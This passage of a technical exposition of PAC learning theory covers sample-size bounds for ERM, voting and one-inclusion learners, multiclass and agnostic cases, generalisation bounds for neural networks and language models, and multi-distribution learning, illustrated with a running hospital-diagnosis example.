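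ERM has to output one of these rules. If it picks a harmless code that hasn't turned up yet, it wrongly flags one patient in 1,000. To be sure of an error rate below 0.1%, the hospital needs records with all 1,000 harmless codes, and the last few take a long time to appear. The hospital needs about 9,900 records for a 95% chance of having them all.

An improper learner can flag nobody until some patient gets worse, and from then on flag everyone with that patient's code. Its error rate reaches 0.1% only if at least 0.1% of patients have the dangerous code and none of them appears in the records, so about 3,000 records are enough. The ratio between the two figures grows like the logarithm of the number of codes, and so like log(1/ε).

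*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) turns this example into a general lower bound. It defines a *hollow star* as a set of labelled inputs that no rule in the class fits, but where changing any single label lets some rule in the class fit. Here, the hollow star is all 1,001 codes, each labelled "stays well". If a class has hollow stars of unlimited size, every proper learner needs the extra factor for some arbitrarily small values of ε.

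For halfspaces in n dimensions, hollow stars have at most n + 2 inputs, so a well-chosen ERM method can avoid the factor, though an arbitrary one may not. The 2015 paper *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* gives the condition under which every ERM method avoids it, and halfspaces in two or more dimensions don't meet that condition. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the *support vector machine*, which picks the separating plane with the widest gap between the two kinds of patient, avoids the factor.

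With ten measurements per patient, at most 11 records determine the plane, and deleting any other record leaves it unchanged. Take m + 1 records, leave out each in turn and train on the rest. The plane can misjudge the missing record only if that record is one of the 11, so the expected risk is at most 11/(m + 1). The high-probability version, with ℓ = 11, is

risk < 2(ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2ℓ).

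For ε = δ = 0.05 it gives 752 records. The best figure for an arbitrary ERM method was 2,809.

### Why voting helps

Most classes don't have a method like this, but a vote among several rules works for all of them. Hanneke (2015) gave the first learner whose sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε for every class, which matches the lower bound, in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, which splits the records into three equal parts, runs the same ERM method on each, and lets the three rules vote. The paper proves that the expected risk is of order d/m and conjectures that the high-probability guarantee is optimal too. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

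The vote is wrong about a patient only if at least two of the three rules are wrong. Suppose the first rule misjudges a share p of patients. The second part of the sample contains about pm/3 such patients, and the second rule classifies them all correctly, because ERM fits its training data in the realizable case. The usual ERM bound, applied only to patients that the first rule misjudges, then implies that the second rule misjudges a share of them of order (d/(pm)) log(pm/d). Multiplying by p gives the share of all patients that both rules misjudge, which is of order (d/m) log(pm/d). Since p is at most of order (d/m) log(m/d), this share is at most of order (d/m) log log(m/d).

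Removing that last remnant was the hard part. Hanneke trains about m^0.79 rules on overlapping subsamples, arranged recursively so that p is already of order d/m at each stage. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that *bagging* also works. This older technique draws each subsample at random with replacement and needs only on the order of log(m/δ) subsamples. The learner in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) also needs only a logarithmic number of voters.

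In the diagnosis-code example, suppose the hospital has 6,000 records and its ERM method picks the lowest-numbered code missing from them. A single rule trained on all the records flags a harmless code about 92% of the time. If the hospital instead trains three rules on 2,000 records each, two of them pick the same harmless code only about 20% of the time. When all three pick different codes, the vote flags nobody, something no rule in the class does.

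### The one-inclusion graph

In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced a different optimal learner that doesn't use ERM at all. In the realizable case, it classifies a new patient from m records as follows.

1. Take the inputs of all m + 1 patients and list every labelling of them that the class can produce. Each labelling is a point of the graph.
2. Join two points with an edge if their labellings differ on exactly one patient.
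3. Give every edge a direction, using only the inputs and not the recorded labels.
4. The recorded labels leave either one or two possible labellings. If there is one, read off the new patient's label. If there are two, an edge joins them, and the prediction is the label at the end to which the edge points.

Suppose each of the m + 1 labels is hidden in turn. The learner makes a mistake exactly when that patient's edge leads away from the true labelling, so the number of mistakes is the number of edges leaving the true labelling. For a class of VC dimension d, the edges can always be directed so that at most d leave any labelling. The new patient is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the expected risk is at most d/(m + 1).

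Temperature cut-offs can label three patients, listed from coolest to hottest, as 000, 001, 011 or 111. These labellings form a chain with three edges. If every edge points towards the labelling with fewer flags, at most one edge leaves each labelling, and the hospital flags a patient only when every cut-off consistent with the records would flag them.

This guarantee holds on average over samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues describe classes for which a one-inclusion learner has, with probability δ, a risk of order d/(δm), so an unlucky sample can lead to a very high risk. A vote among one-inclusion predictors trained on increasingly long initial segments of the data removes the problem. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) gives an explicit sample size for this vote. For two labels, it is 9.64(d + log(2/δ))/ε.

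The table compares the guarantees for halfspaces in ten dimensions in the realizable case, with δ = 0.05.

| Learner | Records for ε = 0.05 | Records for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Any ERM method (Shawe-Taylor and colleagues) | 2,809 | about 201,000 |
| Support vector machine (Bousquet and colleagues) | 752 | about 36,500 |
| Vote of one-inclusion predictors (Pabbaraju) | about 2,830 | about 142,000 |
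| Majority of three (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy) | 2.8 billion | 140 billion |

The last row is so large because the proof has a constant of 10⁷, which is probably a poor guide to how the vote performs in practice.

### When no rule in the class is perfect

The agnostic formulas in the previous section cover the worst case, in which even the best rule may be wrong about half the time. A better guarantee would depend on L*, the lowest risk in the class. In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, gave a learner whose excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

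C · ( √(L*(d + log(48/δ))/m) + (d + log(48/δ))/m ), with C = 2·10⁸.

The learner doesn't need to know L* or δ. Apart from the constant, the bound matches a lower bound that holds for every learner, including improper ones. Its second term gives the classical 1/ε of the realizable case, and its first term, which dominates if L* is 0.3, gives the classical 1/ε² of the agnostic case.

Their method extends the one-inclusion graph. The recorded labels may now match no rule in the class, so the graph contains every possible labelling. To direct an edge, they consider the rule in the class that best fits about half of the other patients, chosen at random. This rule's label for the hidden patient agrees with one end of the edge and disagrees with the other. Each end's share of the edge is the proportion of random halves for which the rule disagrees with it. They use these shares to direct the edges.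 If the best rule in the class misjudges k of the patients, hiding each label in turn then gives at most k + 120√(dk) + 7202d mistakes.

The rest of the method makes the guarantee hold with high probability. It takes about two thirds of the records, trains predictors on longer and longer initial stretches of them, and averages their predictions to give each patient a score between −1 and 1. It then uses the remaining third to choose a cut-off for the score by ERM.

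ERM on the original class has a slightly worse bound. The parts of the first and second terms that depend on d are larger by factors of √log(1/L*) and log(m/d) respectively. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that ERM and all other proper learners cannot avoid the factor √log(1/L*) in the worst case. The next table shows the orders of magnitude for d = 11, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, with every constant set to 1 and log(1/δ) in place of log(48/δ).

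| Best risk in the class | Optimal learner | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| L* = 0.01 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| L* = 0.3 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |

ERM's relative disadvantage is larger when the class contains a very good rule. The value of L* affects the number of records needed more than the choice of learner does. On the same scale, the optimal learner needs about 3,700 records to reach an excess risk of 1 point if L* is 0.01, and about 45,000 if it is 0.3.

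The theorem is useless for planning sample sizes because its actual constant is so large. With L* = 0.01, it would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ records to guarantee an excess risk of at most 5 points, whereas crude counting gave 393,000 for ERM. The theorem does establish how the excess risk depends on m, d, δ and L*.

Knowing that the input determines the label can save a lot of data, even if no rule in the class is perfect. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, assume this and also that any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs. Combining ERM with memorising labels then reduces the sample size from order 1/ε² to order K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on d and δ. The hospital's checklists have K = 1,024, but two patients with the same ten findings can fare differently, so the hospital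 can't use this result.

### More than two labels

ERM can fail much more badly with many labels. Suppose each rule in a class labels half of all possible inputs with a serial number unique to that rule and the rest "ordinary". A single serial number in the records then identifies the true rule, so a learner that answers "ordinary" until one appears needs only ln(1/δ)/ε records, or 60 for ε = δ = 0.05.

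ERM must output one of the rules. If all the patients at this hospital are ordinary, it has to choose a half of the inputs that contains none of those in the records. When there are far more inputs than records, that half typically contains about half of the ordinary inputs, so the risk is about one half. Bousquet and colleagues cite Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's stronger result that, with infinitely many labels, some classes are learnable but not by any proper learner.

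The VC dimension doesn't apply to such classes, and the *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension* takes its place. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce a finite collection of labellings such that, for each labelling and each input, another labelling in the collection differs on that input only. With two labels, it equals the VC dimension. The serial-number class has DS dimension 1.

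A class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension, d_DS, is finite, but until 2026 the best upper bound on the sample size grew as d_DS^1.5. Pabbaraju proved that the sample size needed is of order (d_DS + log(1/δ))/ε. He proved this by showing that the DS dimension limits the edge density of the one-inclusion graph, as Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2014.

In the agnostic case a second quantity matters. The *Natarajan dimension*, d_N, is the largest number of inputs on which the class can choose freely between two fixed labels for each input. Apart from logarithms, the sample size is of order

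d_DS/ε + (d_N + log(1/δ))/ε².

*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) separated the two terms. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) gives the intuition that the DS dimension controls whether the correct label is among the candidates, and the Natarajan dimension controls how hard it is to choose among them. For small ε, the Natarajan dimension matters more.

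One way to choose more carefully among the rules that fit is *local regularisation*, which prefers simple rules and lets the measure of simplicity depend on the patient in question. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (2026) shows that this does not work for every learnable class.

These problems don't affect a hospital with a finite class of rules. The union bound depends on the number of rules, and each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, so the number of labels doesn't matter. If the hospital were choosing among 59,050 rules that each predict one of five outcomes, about 11,740 records would still be enough for ε = δ = 0.05.

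### Learning curves for one fixed domain

A PAC sample size must be large enough for every domain, but a hospital has only one, and its predictor's risk may fall faster with more records than the PAC bound implies. The theory of *universal rates* describes how fast risk falls when the constants in the bound may depend on the domain.

Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that three rates are possible for ERM's excess risk:

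- **Finite classes:** the excess risk falls exponentially in m.
- **Infinite classes of finite VC dimension:** it falls faster than 1/√m on every domain, but no specific faster rate holds for all domains.
- **Classes of infinite VC dimension:** it can fall arbitrarily slowly.

In the realizable case, *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) shows that ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension at a rate of log(m)/m or better. For classes like the diagnosis codes, but with infinitely many codes, ERM can't beat that rate, again because it has to wait for the last codes to appear.

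Exponential decline may only help once the sample is very large. Suppose the best checklist has a risk of 8% and the next best 8.5%. The union bound guarantees that ERM finds the best one with 95% probability only once the hospital has about 1.1 million records. The hospital also doesn't know the gap between the two risks, so it can't work out when the fast decline begins.

Other learners can have better learning curves than ERM. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found the best possible rate for every class. For infinite classes, it depends on *Littlestone trees*, which are branching sequences of questions about inputs. Each answer decides the next question, and every finite run of answers fits some rule in the class. If a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner has an excess risk that falls almost exponentially. One such class is the set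 of whole-number cut-offs from zero upwards. Answering "yes" to "Should the hospital flag patients at 40 degrees?" leaves only the cut-offs from 0 to 40, so that branch of the tree must end. For this class, ERM guarantees only that excess risk falls faster than 1/√m.

### Choosing the class as well as the rule

Approximation error falls as the class grows, and estimation error rises. *Structural risk minimisation* (SRM) uses the data to find the balance. The hospital first fixes a sequence of nested classes H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ …, and gives each class H_k a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It then applies the union bound to each class with failure probability w_kδ in place of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in every class satisfies

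R_D(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( ln(2|H_k|/(w_kδ)) / (2m) ),

and SRM outputs the rule with the lowest right-hand side.

Let H_k be the set of checklists that use at most k findings, with weight w_k = 2^(−k). The next table shows the result for 2,000 records and δ = 0.05, using invented empirical risks.

| Findings allowed | Rules | Lowest empirical risk | Penalty | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 14.0% | 4.3 points | 18.3% |
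| 2 | 202 | 9.0% | 5.1 points | 14.1% |
| 3 | 1,162 | 8.7% | 5.7 points | 14.4% |
| 10 | 59,050 | 8.0% | 7.3 points | 15.3% |

ERM over the whole class would choose the rule in the last row. SRM chooses a checklist with two findings.

The weights are a judgement made before seeing the data, and poor weights can lead to a rule with high risk. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (Pour and Ben-David, 2025) constructs a collection of classes in which, for every sample size m, some domain makes standard SRM output a rule with a risk of exactly one half. The paper's own learner has a risk of order log(m)/√m on the same domain. It trains on subsets of the records, tests the resulting rules on the records left out, and prefers rules that needed only a small subset. Instead of a weight, its guarantee contains the logarithm of the number of ways in which the classes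 look different on the sample. This term is the same for every class, so the guarantee is no weaker for a good rule in a class that seemed unlikely beforehand.

SRM arranges hypothesis classes in a hierarchy, but all the records come from one domain, and the guarantee is about average risk on that domain. This holds even when the classes come from a tree of patients. Pour and Ben-David, for example, consider a hierarchical clustering of the inputs, with one class for each level of the tree.

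### When ERM is enough

With two labels, a class of moderate VC dimension and an ε of a few per cent, ERM is a sensible default. It may need more examples than an optimal rule by a logarithmic factor, but that factor is small here, and the published sample sizes for ERM are often the smallest available. If a halfspace separates the two kinds of patient, the support vector machine is the better choice among ERM methods, because its guarantee requires fewer examples and a computer can find the separating plane efficiently.

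Voting is worth trying when the hospital needs a very low error rate and believes that the class contains a rule that achieves it. Voting uses three or more rules instead of one, which matters if doctors want to read the classifier. If the set of labels is very large, the hospital should check that its class is finite and small enough for the counting formula before relying on ERM. If it can't decide how complex the rules should be, it can use SRM, provided it fixes the classes and weights in advance.

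The hospital can also compare an ERM rule and a vote on fresh records. With 95% probability, 877 records are enough to estimate both error rates to within 5 percentage points.

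## Checking what the bounds say about a large neural network

The hospital's checklists and halfspaces have VC dimensions of at most 15, so a few thousand records can give a useful guarantee. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters. The same formulas apply, but their upper limit on the error rate often exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A short calculation can check whether this happens.

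### Inserting the size of the network

A bound on error is *vacuous* if the best rule available without training would meet it. With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so an informative bound has to be below 90%. If 5% of patients get worse, predicting that nobody will is wrong 5% of the time, so a bound of 20% is useless to the hospital, even though it is well below the 50% error of a coin toss.

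Take a network with 1,649,402 weights that sorts pictures into ten classes after training on 50,000 examples. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are at most 2^52,780,864 such networks, and ln|H| is about 36.6 million. The union bound, in its one-sided form, guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the risk is at most

R_S(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

For δ = 0.05 the second term is 19.1, or 1,910 percentage points. Even if the network fits every training picture, it takes more than 22.6 million pictures to bring this bound below 90%. Reducing the second term to 5 percentage points would take about 7.3 billion.

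### Counting what a transformer can do

Using a sharper measure of the class does not fix the calculation. Today's large language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, are built on a design called the *transformer*. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) bounded its VC dimension in terms of the number of weights W, the number of layers L, and the input length T in tokens. The VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and some transformer within those limits has a VC dimension of order LW log(TW/L).

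The upper bound comes from counting the discrete choices the network makes. In each layer, each attention head picks the earlier position with the highest score, and each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once these choices are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and a classical theorem limits how many sign patterns such polynomials can produce. The number of comparisons grows like T³, where T is the input length, but the bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so the input length has little effect.

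The lower bound uses an input that lists every possible string of about log₂T labels. One attention step looks up one string and so sets about log₂T labels. Repeating this in every layer, for a number of groups of inputs proportional to W, shatters a set whose size is of order LW log T.

A model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and inputs of 4,096 tokens is modest by current standards. With every constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, both formulas give it a VC dimension of about 10¹³. By the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, a learner would need trillions of independent labelled inputs to reach an error of 5% on the worst domain. Doubling the input length would raise these figures by only about 2%.

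Part of this capacity is unavailable in practice because the theorem allows weights of unlimited precision. The lower-bound construction stores a list of 32 positions in a single number, which takes about 416 bits here. If the weights have 16 bits each, there are at most 2^(112 billion) models, so the VC dimension is at most 112 billion. Even then, the realizable counting formula gives a sample size of about 1.6 trillion examples. The theorem also assumes hard attention, which selects one position (or averages over ties), instead of the usual softmax attention, which mixes all positions. For softmax, Yang, Srebro and Li know of no upper bound better than a polynomial in T.

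They also studied models that write out intermediate steps before answering. If the training data contain every step, a learner can choose any transformer that reproduces all of them. With T′ steps, this takes on the order of LW log((T + T′)W)/ε examples, ignoring a factor of log(1/ε) and the confidence term. No other way of using the steps can do much better in the worst case.

### Fitting random labels

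Networks with far more weights than training examples often do well on new data, so results in practice are evidently better than the worst case. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, showed why no better count of the class could close the gap between the worst case and practice. They trained the picture classifier from the worked example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random class.

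With the true labels, the network classified all the training pictures and 85.75% of new ones correctly. With random labels it again fitted all the training pictures, but it classified only 9.78% of new ones correctly, no better than guessing. On the much larger ImageNet collection, with 1,000 classes, another network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Standard measures against overfitting do not explain the good result on true labels, because adding two of them (altered copies of the pictures and a penalty on large weights) raised test accuracy only to 89.05%.

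Both runs used the same network, training method and number of examples, so a bound that depends only on these has the same value for both. That value must be at least about 90 points, even for the true labels, because the gap with random labels was that large. An informative bound has to use something that differs between the runs, such as the final weights or the data.

### Restricting the class to what training reaches

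One possible remedy is to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that training produces on typical samples from the domain. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives a case in which even this fails.

Each input has a short signal part, which determines the label (+1 or −1), and a very long noise part, which is random and symmetric around zero. The learner scores an input by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates. It starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step, which amounts to adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. It classifies an input correctly if the score has the same sign as the label.

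1. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 to this product. The noise contributes almost nothing, because random directions in a space of very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The rule is almost always right.
2. On a training input, the noise contributes a further 32, because the weights contain that input's own noise. The rule is right again.
3. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the signals and labels. The signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes −32, so the rule is wrong on every one of these inputs.

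The reversed sample is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can fail on a small fraction δ of samples, but that is too few to include one from every such pair. So the bound must cover at least one sample on which a reachable rule has an empirical risk of 100% and a true risk near zero. The gap is close to 100 percentage points however many examples there are, provided the noise part is long enough.

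Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network trained to separate points on two concentric spheres. The network had a small error on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere, it misclassified nearly all of them.

The construction rules out a two-sided guarantee. A one-sided guarantee, that the true risk is never far *above* the empirical risk, still holds because every reachable rule has a low true risk. But this proof requires already knowing that they do.

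### Bounds that use the trained weights

Norm and margin bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. The *margin* is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest score. A layer's *norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. If the product of the norms is small compared with the margin, small changes to the weights do not change the predictions, and the class of networks behaves as if it were smaller. But ten layers that each stretch by a factor of 3 give a product of 59,049. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports that such bounds are generally vacuous and have sometimes been higher for networks that did better on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter found that some of these bounds grew as the training set grew, while the test error fell.

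*PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over networks. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

average R_D(h) ≤ average R_S(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ),

where both averages are over networks h drawn from Q. The terms are as follows.

- **P, the prior,** is a distribution over networks that the user fixes before seeing the sample. The bound is valid for any such P, but a poor choice makes it large.
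- **Q, the posterior,** is the distribution that training produces. It may depend on the data in any way.
- **KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence,** is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as training concentrates on networks that P made unlikely.
- **ln(2√m/δ)** pays for the confidence level. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is only 9.1.

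Suppose P adds random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each starting weight, and Q adds the same noise to each trained weight. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2 × 0.1², regardless of how many weights there are. If training moved the weights a distance of 10, the divergence is 5,000, and with 50,000 examples the square root is about 22 points. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017, searching for the Q that made the bound smallest, and got an informative bound for a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Their guarantee covers a network with random weights drawn from Q, not the single network that ordinary training returns.

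The prior can affect the bound more than anything else. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers the search for the best instruction to give a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ instructions of 20 tokens, and a uniform prior P over them adds about 76 percentage points to the error bound with 200 examples. A prior that favours sensible instructions might give the chosen one a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, which would reduce the addition to about 33 points.

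In *compression* bounds, Q puts all its weight on one network, so the divergence becomes ln(1/P(h)). The result is the weighted union bound used in structural risk minimisation. The prior halves a network's probability for each extra bit in its description, so the divergence is the network's compressed length in bits times ln 2, plus a small term for marking where the description ends.

Such a bound does distinguish the two runs of Zhang and colleagues. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 pictures with ten classes, and each needs a different network to fit it. Most of these networks therefore need descriptions of at least about 166,000 bits, which makes the square root larger than 1. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) saw a related effect in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language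 Models*. They trained small language models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random, and then stored the weights with less and less precision. Accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on those generated by formulas.

### Stability and information

*Algorithmic stability*, developed by Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002, is a property of the training method. Let β be the most that the loss on any input can change when we replace one training example. Then the expected risk is at most β above the expected empirical risk, because a training example differs from a fresh one only in that it was in the sample. For some simple methods with a penalty on large weights, β shrinks like 1/m. The network of Zhang and colleagues had a gap of 90 percentage points on random labels, so its β is at least about 0.9 in the worst case.

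Stability can therefore explain the good result on true labels only if it is measured on the actual data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) computes data-dependent bounds that hold on average over samples, for networks trained on handwritten digits and ImageNet and for a small classifier on top of a language model. The bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. An older data-dependent formula in the same comparison repeatedly gave values below the error it was meant to bound, so a formula of this kind needs checking before use.

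*Information-theoretic* bounds ask how much the trained model reveals about its training set. The mutual information between the two can be unlimited, even for the hospital's temperature cut-offs. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, use a more careful measure. Draw m pairs of examples, toss a coin to pick the training example from each pair, and let I be the information that the model's errors on all 2m examples reveal about the coin tosses. Then

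expected risk ≤ 2 × expected empirical risk + 3I/m.

If a method reveals every toss, I = m ln 2 and the bound exceeds 200%. For ERM on a class of VC dimension d, I is at most d ln m + 2. With ten-dimensional halfspaces, 10,000 records and a perfect fit, the bound guarantees an expected risk of at most 3.1%. Hanneke and Wang remove the factor ln m by taking a vote among five rules. Estimating I for a large network generally requires training it many times on different halves of the data, and the result holds only on average over samples.

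### The tightest bounds for language models

The tightest recent bounds come from counting only the bits needed to describe a small update to an existing model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted guard models, which label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They froze the original weights, trained as few as one number per layer, and rounded them to a few bits. For a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, the smallest update takes 64 bits plus 16 for a common scale.

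By the PAC-Bayes formula above, a 100-bit update adds about 22 percentage points to the error bound with 792 examples and about 1 point with 300,567. LoRA, the usual kind of small update, took at least 800,000 bits in these experiments, and its bound was vacuous in every case. However, LoRA was more accurate. On the largest dataset, the best certified model was wrong on 16.2% of test cases, compared with 14.1% for the same model with a LoRA update.

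Lamb and colleagues bound the probability that the guard model mislabels a new prompt-answer pair. The bound applies only if the pair comes from the same mix of prompts and the same answering model, with the same settings, as the sample. The original guard model adds nothing to the bound's complexity term only if its developers did not train it on the sample, so using a public benchmark requires some care. The bound also does not explain how the original 8 billion weights came to be useful.

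Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a lower bound on the share of new tasks that a model with 4 billion weights will solve after training by trial and error on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or database queries. The guaranteed accuracy is 6–11% below the measured accuracy and 9–51% above the model's accuracy before training, a stricter baseline than guessing. The method first trains a large update with no limit on its size, then trains a tiny one to imitate it. Only the tiny update counts towards the bound, because the formula does not depend on how that update was found. The tiny update consists of 3,984 numbers with five possible values each, and its size lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 8 points with 456,285 mathematics problems.

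Lotfi and colleagues bound the error of whole models, counting every weight in the penalty. They used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 with weights rounded to 2 bits, and 1.2 trillion tokens of text. They bound an unusual quantity, the model's average error when every context in the data is kept fixed and the next token is drawn again. The guarantee does not cover new contexts, although an estimate of this quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes had a 97.9% correlation with their accuracy on other tasks. The guarantee also weakens as models get larger. By the counting formula, the penalty is about 6 points for 7 billion weights and 20 for 70 billion, and the guaranteed error rises from 47.5% to 58.3% although the larger model fits the text better.

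Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave the model unchanged and count the internal features it uses. They measure loss in bits per token, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The table compares these results and includes measured values where they are for the same quantity as the bound.

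| Model and data | Quantity | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, 300,567 examples (Lamb and colleagues) | Error, safe or unsafe | 16.9% | 16.2% | 50% |
| Guard model, 792 examples (Lamb and colleagues) | Error, safe or unsafe | 36.0% | 15.8% | 50% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights (Lotfi and colleagues) | Error on the redrawn next token | 47.5% | | 99.99% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | Bits per token | 13.60 | | 17.97 |

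Most of these guarantees apply to a compressed or specially trained model, and the original may behave differently. Bazinet and colleagues address this by bounding the error of a simple model and how often the original disagrees with it. If the simple model's error is guaranteed to be at most 10%, and the original disagrees with it on at most 3% of inputs, the original is wrong at most 13% of the time. Estimating the disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels.

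### Testing the finished model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that simply applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model would give a tighter bound than theirs. For 10,000 fresh labelled examples and δ = 0.05,

√( ln(2/δ) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.0136,

so the measured error of one finished model is within about 1.4 points of its true error, with 95% confidence. The size of the network and the way it was trained make no difference. If the model makes no mistakes on the 10,000 examples, a direct calculation puts its true error below 0.03%. The examples have to be independent draws from the domain, and nobody may have used them to train or choose the model.

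Examples held out for testing can't also be used for training, which matters when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues compared their bounds with held-out tests. On their two smallest datasets, the test gave the tighter guarantee once about 10% of the data was held out, or 79 and 134 examples. On a dataset of 28,984 examples, holding out about 1% was enough. On the largest dataset, the two guarantees stayed within 3 points of each other.

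A held-out test cannot show before training how many examples a network will need, and it does not explain the result. Two models with the same test error receive the same guarantee, even if one needed an update of a thousand bits and the other a million. Compression bounds are also available only after training, but they relate the generalisation gap to the size of the update, which a designer can change.

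The test also covers only the domain that supplied the examples. Zhu and colleagues show that if the model was chosen without looking at a new domain's data, the bound for that domain drops the term for describing the update and keeps only a Hoeffding term, which depends on the number of labelled examples from that domain. A hospital that wants the same 1.4-point margin for a sister hospital therefore needs 10,000 labelled records from there as well.

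## Covering every known domain, in a list or a tree

Suppose a health service runs 100 hospitals and wants one classifier that works well in all of them. Each hospital is a domain with its own mix of patients, and the service can request labelled records from any hospital. The number of records needed to train the classifier depends on how the service collects them and on what it compares the classifier with.

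### A list of domains

*Multi-distribution learning* is the task of finding one predictor that does nearly as well as possible on the worst domain in a list. Write R_i(f) for the risk of f at hospital i. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output f must satisfy

max R_i(f) ≤ min max R_i(h) + ε,

where each maximum is over the n hospitals and the minimum is over all h in H. The benchmark on the right is the best shared rule, the one with the lowest error rate at its worst hospital.

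The direct method is to collect equally many records from every hospital and pick the rule whose highest empirical risk is lowest. The union bound has to cover every rule at every hospital, so each hospital must supply

m ≥ 2 ln(2n|H|/δ) / ε²

records. For the 59,050 checklists, 100 hospitals and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 15,425 per hospital, or about 1.54 million in total. Every estimate is then within 2.5 points of the truth, and the three-line argument for ERM works with the highest error rate in place of the error rate.

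For a class of VC dimension d, the total is of order nd/ε². Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, credits Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) with showing that uniform convergence on every domain needs this many records. With the same records, each hospital could run ERM by itself and come within 5 points of its own best checklist. The direct method therefore gains nothing if the hospitals share a good rule.

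A learner can need fewer records if it decides where to sample as it goes, which is called adaptive or on-demand sampling. This is easiest to see when some rule in the class is perfect at every hospital. The service pools equal numbers of records from all 100 hospitals and learns a rule with an average error of ε/4. Fewer than half of the hospitals can then have an error rate above ε/2, and a short test at each one shows which can keep the rule. The service repeats the process with the remaining hospitals, and none are left after at most seven rounds.

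Blum and colleagues analysed this method in 2017. According to *Communication-Aware Collaborative Learning* (2020), it needs about ln n times as much data as learning for one domain, provided n ln n is at most of order d. The 2017 method for a single shared classifier needed about ln² n times as much. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced that factor to ln n and proved that no method can avoid it when n is at most polynomial in d. For 100 domains, ln n is about 4.6 and ln² n about 21, while training separately for each domain needs 100 times as much data as learning for one.

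### A game against the worst domain

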